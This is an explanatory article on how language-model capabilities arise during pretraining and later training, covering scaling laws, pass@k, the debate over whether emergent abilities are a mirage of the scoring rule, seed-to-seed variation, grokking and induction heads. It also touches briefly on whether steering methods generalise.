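# How language models gain new capabilities in training, and whether methods for steering them generalise

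## What does it mean for a model to gain a capability, or to be steered?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. The network is a long calculation containing millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training it on huge amounts of text. During training, the model learns to translate, write software and solve equations without anyone programming it to do so. Researchers disagree about when each ability appears, what causes it and how well anyone could have predicted it.

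Researchers also disagree about steering, which is any deliberate method of directing what a model does. A developer can reword the prompt (the text the model receives), train the model further, or change the numbers the network computes while it runs. A method that works in one demonstration may fail on another kind of request or on another model.

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do when prompted and scored in a specified way. The same model may fail an arithmetic problem when asked for only the answer but solve it when asked to show its working, so whether it can do arithmetic depends on how it is prompted and scored. Emergence is the appearance of a capability that smaller models, or earlier stages of the same model, did not show.

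### How a model turns text into predictions

Before text enters the network, a program cuts it into tokens, pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Common words end up as one token, while a rarer word such as "highest" may split into "high" and "est". At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Because of that random choice, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

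Training compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it: about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. "The loss" of a model usually means the average over a large body of text. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into an architecture, a dataset, an objective such as the loss, and a rule for updating the weights from a random start. In its simplest form the rule is

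$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each update moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, so if a capability appears early in one run, the timing may be partly luck. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Researchers with a series of checkpoints can test the model as it was at each of those points.

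Most current language models share an architecture, the transformer. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe an example of modest size, with 16 billion weights, of which it uses 2.8 billion on any one token. Its vocabulary has 128,896 tokens. The network first turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers and then passes that list through 27 layers. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, 16 attention heads decide which earlier tokens to draw information from. The other part, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. In a standard transformer both parts add their output to the running list:

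$$h_k = h_{k-1} + f_k(h_{k-1})$$

Here $h_k$ is the list after k parts and $f_k$ is the calculation that part k performs. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Later layers work from the sum, so anything added to it can affect all the computation that follows. This is why some researchers steer models by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations.

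### The stages of training

Pretraining starts from random weights and uses most of the training text. Instella-MoE was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but has not been trained to answer requests. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

Mid-training comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The data leans towards code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, mixed with general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists typical aims, including handling longer inputs and preparing the model for post-training, and says the term reportedly comes from a mid-2024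 OpenAI job description. Instella-MoE's mid-training used about 100 billion tokens, around 1.4% of its pretraining total. Its developers then increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to about 65,000.

Strictly, a base model has had only pretraining, but developers use the term more loosely. Liu and colleagues label a checkpoint "Base" after it has been through mid-training and the extension to longer inputs. A "base model" in a published comparison may therefore have already trained on a good deal of material chosen to teach reasoning, and anyone who credits a later stage with a new capability needs to know whether the base model had that training.

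Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as the scores. Many developers now replace this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate rating network.

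In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a number or running code against tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the process as two workloads, a generator that writes attempts and a trainer that updates the model on them. A popular version has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards each attempt by how it compares with the others. In this version, the model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all succeed or all fail, because there is no difference to reward. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, therefore discarded problems that their model already solved too often. So it matters a great deal in RLVR whether the model solves a problem rarely or never, and researchers dispute how much of what RLVR adds was already in the base model.

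Developers choose the order of these stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training its reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5, another open model, has reinforcement learning before DPO, and one experimental line of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Developers of such open models often release a checkpoint for each stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) used these to follow a change in behaviour step by step. Without these checkpoints, an outsider can compare only the first and last versions and has to guess which stage caused the change.

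### What a scaling law predicts

Larger models with more training text reach a lower loss, and they do so regularly enough for a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the version that became standard:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. The remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

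The constants need care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the printed constants fitted them badly, partly through rounding and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

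For a model with 7 billion weights and 140 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.17. With ten times as many weights and tokens, which takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, the loss falls to about 1.97. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from about 11% to about 14%, with a ceiling near 16%.

That looks like a small improvement for a hundredfold increase, and it would be hard to guess from those percentages what new things the larger model could do. The formula is still useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Hoffmann's team used their results to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, with the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-weight Gopher but about four times the data. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style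 test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that, even for loss, the formula's predictions get worse with a larger gap in computation between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. Simon and colleagues also point out that nobody can yet explain why the exponents take the values they do.

A model's scores on specific tasks often don't improve predictably as its loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. The experimental set-up also mattered. Scores on a common-sense quiz followed an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another that differed in details such as the number of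 answer choices.

Loss does carry information about skills, though. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have much the same capabilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ. The two results are compatible, because models with equal loss can have equal skills even if nobody could predict those skills before training a model to that loss. The correspondence also concerns only pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift task scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

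### Never, rarely, or only when asked in a certain way

"The model can't do it" may mean that the model never succeeds, that it rarely succeeds, or that it succeeds only when prompted in a certain way. We can't tell which is true from a single test score.

The usual instrument for separating "rarely" from "never" is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

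$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁶) and a 92% chance in 256. A user who tries once would call the model incapable, while someone who can run 256 attempts and has a program to pick out the right answer would call it fairly reliable.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed how large the effect can be. They tested Codex, a model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written problems with automatic tests. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Success rates varied widely between problems. If every problem had had a 28.8% success rate per attempt, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the roughly 30% left unsolved must have had rates far below the average. Three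 of the problems printed in the paper had single-attempt rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k from the n would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

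Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at a problem and exactly one is right. A random 100 of those attempts will include the right one half the time, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%. The simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^100 with p = 0.005, would give 39%.

A high pass@k can come from luck rather than skill. On a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing would solve about 23% of problems within 256 attempts. Repeated failures also do not prove that a model can never solve a problem, only that it did not in that many attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1.5% on a problem will still fail 200 times in a row about one time in twenty.

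More attempts also don't show whether the model would succeed if someone asked differently, because all k attempts use the same prompt. Getting a model to show a capability it already has is called elicitation, and small changes can affect it. Van Duijn and colleagues note that changing or reordering a few words can alter the answer, and that a few worked examples in the prompt can guide the model without changing its weights. Sampling settings also matter. For one mid-sized model, Chen's team got the best single-attempt results with little randomness in choosing tokens, and the best results over a hundred attempts with more.

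Further training makes it harder to distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one. GPT-3, the general model from which Codex descends, solved none of the 164 problems, while Codex solved more than a quarter after training on 100 billion tokens of code. In this case, the code probably supplied most of the ability, because Chen's team found that starting from a pretrained model sped up training but did not improve final performance.

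### Three ways for steering to generalise

Suppose a company wants its model to admit when it is unsure. It might put an instruction in the prompt, fine-tune the model on answers that admit uncertainty, or add a steering vector to the model's activations. If the method works on the questions the company tried, asking whether it generalises can mean three things.

A method may carry over to new inputs, meaning questions of the same sort that were not used to build it. This is the usual sense of generalisation in machine learning, and researchers check it by holding some examples back. This is difficult when the pretraining data covers much of the internet. Chen's team wrote their problems by hand because public code collections already contained solutions to many existing ones.

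The effect of steering may carry over to new settings for the same model. A model that admits doubt in the short chats where the company tested it may not do so in very different situations, such as a chat in another language, the end of a very long conversation, or a task it works through with software tools and no person reading each step.

A method may also carry over to other models, with the same prompt, training recipe or vector having the same effect on each. Success with new questions is weak evidence that it will. The starting point can matter even within one family of models. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning brought larger gains when it followed DPO than when it came directly after supervised fine-tuning.

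Three questions remain in dispute. The first is how capabilities arise in pretraining and in later reinforcement learning, and how far anyone can predict them. The second is whether methods for directing a model's behaviour still work in new situations and on other models. The third is whether further progress needs a new theory of learning or intelligence, or only better use of existing methods.

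## Do capabilities really appear suddenly?

The best-known argument that capabilities appear suddenly comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. On a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion weights, and its score rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA stayed near zero until 68 billion.

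Another of their examples was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no redesign of either, beat guessing. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict from a series of small models what the next larger one will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

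Wei and colleagues noted that the size at which an ability appears can differ between models. PaLM with 62 billion weights beat guessing on 14 tasks where larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, possibly because its training data was better.

### Could the scoring rule create the jump?

Many of these tasks give credit only for a completely correct answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly, as a power law, with the number of weights N. The probability of getting one token right is then

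$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the probability of getting all of them right is $p(N)^L$. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

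Each row has roughly half the loss per token of the row above. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying model size by the same factor, so the four models would be about evenly spaced on the logarithmic size axis that these charts use. A model one step smaller than the smallest of these, with 36% accuracy per token, would get the whole answer right about once in 27,000 attempts. A chart of whole-answer accuracy would be flat and then climb steeply, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

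Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that mishandles a carry may get several digits of a sum wrong together. Even so, the formula produces curves of much the same shape as the published ones.

Small tests make the flat part of a performance curve look flatter than it is. For example, a model with a true success rate of 0.6% has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

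Schaeffer's team tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on fully correct answers.

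Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get right. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit if it gives the right one a 45% probability and full credit if it gives it 55%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark reports how often some continuous score passes a cut-off. The average over a whole test jumps only if the scores on many questions pass the cut-off at about the same model size. Otherwise, it rises gradually.

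Many of the reported jumps come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the BIG-Bench jumps on a hand-made list occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the benchmark uses each rule, since a very common rule would account for most jumps anyway. The team got more direct evidence by rescoring LaMDA. On four tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The team also created jumps deliberately by changing how it scored some image-compressing networks. Their reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the team counted only images below a chosen error.

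Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". But the paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that nothing in it rules out real ones.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

A smoother score helps only if it measures the ability in question. For example, if each digit is a token and the correct answer is 3,417, an answer of 9,417 is one edit away but wrong by 6,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task.

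*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out a different problem with the Brier score, where lower is better. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model looks much better, although neither uses the questions, so only a score below 0.75 shows skill. Du and colleagues think that only the largest model did better than chance on the four LaMDA tasks, though this depends on their guess about how Schaeffer's team normalised the scores.

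They also proposed plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. At the same loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were the English exam MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and a set of maths word problems in English and in Chinese translation. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed. The two exams showed the same threshold when the researchers measured the probability of the right option or the Brier score.

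A threshold in loss would explain the jumps that Wei and colleagues saw, because larger models usually reach a lower loss. It would also explain how a smaller model with more training data can have an ability that a larger one lacks. But the evidence is narrow, because two of the four benchmarks are the same problems in two languages and the continuous scores cover only the exams. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and this mix of text, so it isn't comparable with the losses from Hoffmann's formula. Scores rise gradually once the loss is below the threshold, so only the start of improvement is sudden.

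Some of the researchers behind the scoring objection later found that smooth scores do not make multiple-choice results predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions across five families of models. For about 90% of questions on ARC Challenge, a science exam, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. That share fell to 40% when the researchers divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options. As a model grows, it may give more probability to a plausible wrong answer as well as to the right one. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the stronger correlations.

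Some tasks are also impossible for a network that is too small. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. No scoring rule can remove that limit, but it is unclear how many jumps in real language models have such a cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

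### The same model, trained hundreds of times

Most charts of capability against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed.

Their main task was adding long numbers. The researchers trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so the models had to learn a method that works beyond the lengths seen in training. To make this learnable, the researchers had the models write their answers backwards and gave them hints showing which digits line up. They trained 200 models at each size, in two series. One series kept six layers and varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and the other kept eight heads per layer and varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers.

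At many model sizes the scores were bimodal, with one peak for runs that failed and another for runs that succeeded. As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except in the step from two layers to three.

That exception suggests that a model needs a minimum capacity to succeed. Every run failed in the smallest models. A group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers in one series and at two heads in the other. Success became the usual result only in larger models, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

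In the second task, models counted from one number to another. The sequences went up to 30 in training and 60 in the test, and each model size was run with 250 seeds. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the trained lengths, but all of them failed at 60, whatever their width. As four-layer models became wider, their average score fell and then rose again. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better with width.

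To compare seeds, Zhao's team used a measure of suddenness from BIG-Bench, which Schaeffer's team had also used:

$$B = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\text{median}\left((y_{i+1}-y_i)^2\right)}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score at the i-th model size, and I(y) is the gap between the best and worst scores, made negative if the best score comes at a smaller size than the worst. B is large when most changes in score from one size to the next are tiny and one is huge. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 95 and 97% give a B of about 61, while scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% give 4.

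Of the 250 seeds tried on the counting task, seed 93 gave the most sudden curve and seed 205 the one closest to a straight line, with the same data and training settings. These extremes show what can happen, but other seeds will mostly fall somewhere between them. The same seed also produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws, one for each size.

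The two groups remained when Zhao's team replaced exact match with a continuous score. They scored each answer by the highest loss on any token, because an average over all the tokens would hide a single wrong digit. The addition results still had two clear peaks, but on the counting task the failed runs were more spread out.

### Does this happen in language models?

Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao's team took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%, far below guessing, because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every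 run scored at about the level of guessing or better.

At the 10% mixture, the distribution of loss on MMLU answers across runs also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), while that of the general training loss had only one. The runs differed mainly in whether they learned to answer in the right format, and partly in whether they recovered some knowledge. With the same mixture, all runs of the 1.5-billion-weight version scored around guessing level or better. That model was also trained for five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller one, so its size may not fully explain the better scores.

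In a third experiment, small transformers learned from scratch to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb will instead produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and the researchers varied how many of the other sentences favoured the correct one. When 90% did, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the test, following neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some consistently followed the wrong rule and scored 0%.

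### What one run per size can show

Suppose a capability has a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of appearing at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see a single jump from failure to success 57% of the time, and it could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. About 41% of the time, some larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Even ten runs at the smallest size would miss the capability about one time in three. One run per size therefore cannot show where a capability becomes possible, or whether it appears suddenly or gradually.

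Seeds usually matter less for broad averages. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs whose loss had spiked during training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-weight models with different seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

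Models with similar average scores can still differ on individual answers. Van der Wal's models agreed only moderately on these, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models on the narrow task of repeating a pattern from the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million weights.

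Larger models may be more consistent across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-weight models trained with eight seeds. Zhao's largest model had only 1.5 billion weights, so those results don't show how much the abilities of today's largest models depend on luck.

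### Which senses of "sudden" survive?

A jump in exact-match scores is real for someone who needs a whole answer to be right, whatever causes it. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. The scoring objection shows only that these scores can jump without an abrupt change in the model's accuracy on each token.

There is good evidence for a minimum capacity on artificial tasks, where researchers can train hundreds of models and see every small one fail. Two models of the same size can also differ sharply in whether they have a capability, even when it is measured with a continuous score. A threshold in pretraining loss is plausible for exams and maths problems, but needs testing on more tasks and other training data. Whether a capability appears suddenly during a single training run is a separate question, because a model can learn something abruptly even if the average over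 many runs improves smoothly.

The least supported idea is that each capability has a critical size at which models in general acquire it. The size at which models acquire a capability varies with the training data and, in the experiments with many seeds, with chance. It is more accurate to give the probability that a model of a given size, trained in a given way, will learn the task.

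## What changes inside a network when a capability appears?

During training, a model's score on a task can stay flat for thousands of steps and then rise sharply. The weights keep changing throughout, so researchers have looked inside networks for progress that the score does not show.

### Grokking: a jump after steady progress

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks could go from guessing on unseen examples to answering them perfectly, long after memorising their training examples. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

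Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside one such network. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

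The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as a set of angles on a circle, combines the angles for a and b, and scores each possible answer c with a sum of waves:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

The network uses waves of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own strength α. Every wave peaks at the right answer, but a single wave barely separates it from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five waves are added at equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer about 1.4.

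Once Nanda's team knew the method, they could measure how much the network was using it at each point in training. They computed a "restricted loss" by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's output. For the "excluded loss", they removed those five and tested the network on its training pairs to measure how well it did from memory alone.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers. Excluded loss fell, and the five frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, because the network was relying more on rotation and less on memory. Its ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the general method was already in place and the network discarded its memorised answers.

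The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights. Weight decay favours rotation over memorisation because rotation needs smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that the same delay occurs in a much simpler model, linear regression with weight decay, and that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove it.

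Nanda's measures explain the jump but could not have predicted it, because nobody knows which frequencies to track until the network has learned them.

It is also unclear how much grokking matters for language models, which see most of their training text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, and found that scores on related benchmark questions often rose later. The delay differed between groups of data, so the scores did not all rise at once.

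The parallel with grokking is loose. A model can have a low loss on a passage before training on it, in which case it has not memorised the passage in the usual sense. The researchers also grouped questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and this grouping alone makes each group's accuracy rise sharply.

### Induction heads and learning from context

In grokking, the network has already fitted its training data when its performance on held-out data jumps. In language models, the training loss itself sometimes falls abruptly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked one of these falls to induction heads, a kind of attention head.

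Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached another "Mrs". In an earlier layer, one attention head has copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position at the start of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before. In a later layer, the induction head attends to the position whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability that the token there comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

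Olsson's team measured learning from context as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

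Two changes that happen at the same time may have a common cause. For instance, the models may simply have learned to combine the work of different layers, which would help with many things at once. Olsson's team therefore altered the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally never show the jump, then showed it, and two-layer models showed it sooner.

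In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the measured learning from context. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head after training shows only that the finished model depends on it. The change of architecture is better evidence that the ability appears because induction heads form. Olsson's team ran no removal experiments on their largest models and had only about 15 checkpoints for them.

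Later work has narrowed the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied how 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is often what "in-context learning" means. They found that this ability depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a model's activations can make it do the task even when the examples in its prompt are useless.

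Some heads do both jobs, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as much harm as removing heads at random. Induction heads may still help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Accuracy on the worked-example tasks began to rise when the induction heads appeared and then kept rising gradually.

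The jump does not seem to need special training data when it happens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly through training, and that the heads kept developing even with 95% of the examples in the critical period masked. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), batch size and context length predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the text.

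### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

Induction heads suggest that a model may improve little for a long time, until the right attention pattern forms, and then improve quickly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested this on a small scale. They trained a one-layer transformer to add each number in a list to the one before it, modulo 17. The loss barely moved between about steps 50 and 150, but attention was already shifting towards the right numbers. When they trained a new network starting with the embeddings and attention weights from the finished one, the plateau disappeared. Starting with the finished feed-forward network instead did not remove it.

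In June 2026, Baherwani and colleagues extended the test to pretrained language models. They used the same five sizes of Pythia model as van der Wal's team, up to 410 million weights, with ten seeds of each and 154 checkpoints per run, most of them 1,000 steps apart. There were four tasks, each built on a single prompt:

- **Copying:** the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last token, which the model must supply.
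- **In-context repetition:** the model must follow "atten" with "tion", having seen the whole word earlier.
- **Pattern completion:** the model must give the next number in a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something away, so the next word should be "Mary".

A capability counted as present if the correct token was the model's most probable next token at the final checkpoint. To find when it first appeared, the researchers tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, kept the half in which the answer changed from wrong to right, and repeated the process. They took the midpoint between the last failure and the first success as the point when the capability appeared. This search takes at most eight tests for 154 checkpoints. It works only if a model keeps a capability once it has it, which the researchers confirmed.

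That point varied widely between seeds, but larger models reached it earlier on average. The accompanying essay, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), describes a 410-million-weight model whose probability of giving the right answer on the copying task stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Probability is a continuous score, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot explain this jump, though the rise may still have been gradual within those steps.

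The team then compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded one head's attention pattern, meaning how much each position draws from each earlier one. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing that head's own pattern with the recorded one. The head now outputs S′V instead of SV, where S′ is the recorded pattern, S is the head's own pattern, and V is the information available at each position. V still comes from the earlier checkpoint, so any improvement must be due to where the head attends.

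After patching every head separately, they ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the right answer, then patched the best ones together, up to 16 at a time. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads closed more of it. On the copying task, patching two heads was enough for most of the gain. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied, much like the pair in an induction circuit. In the Mary and John task, one head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

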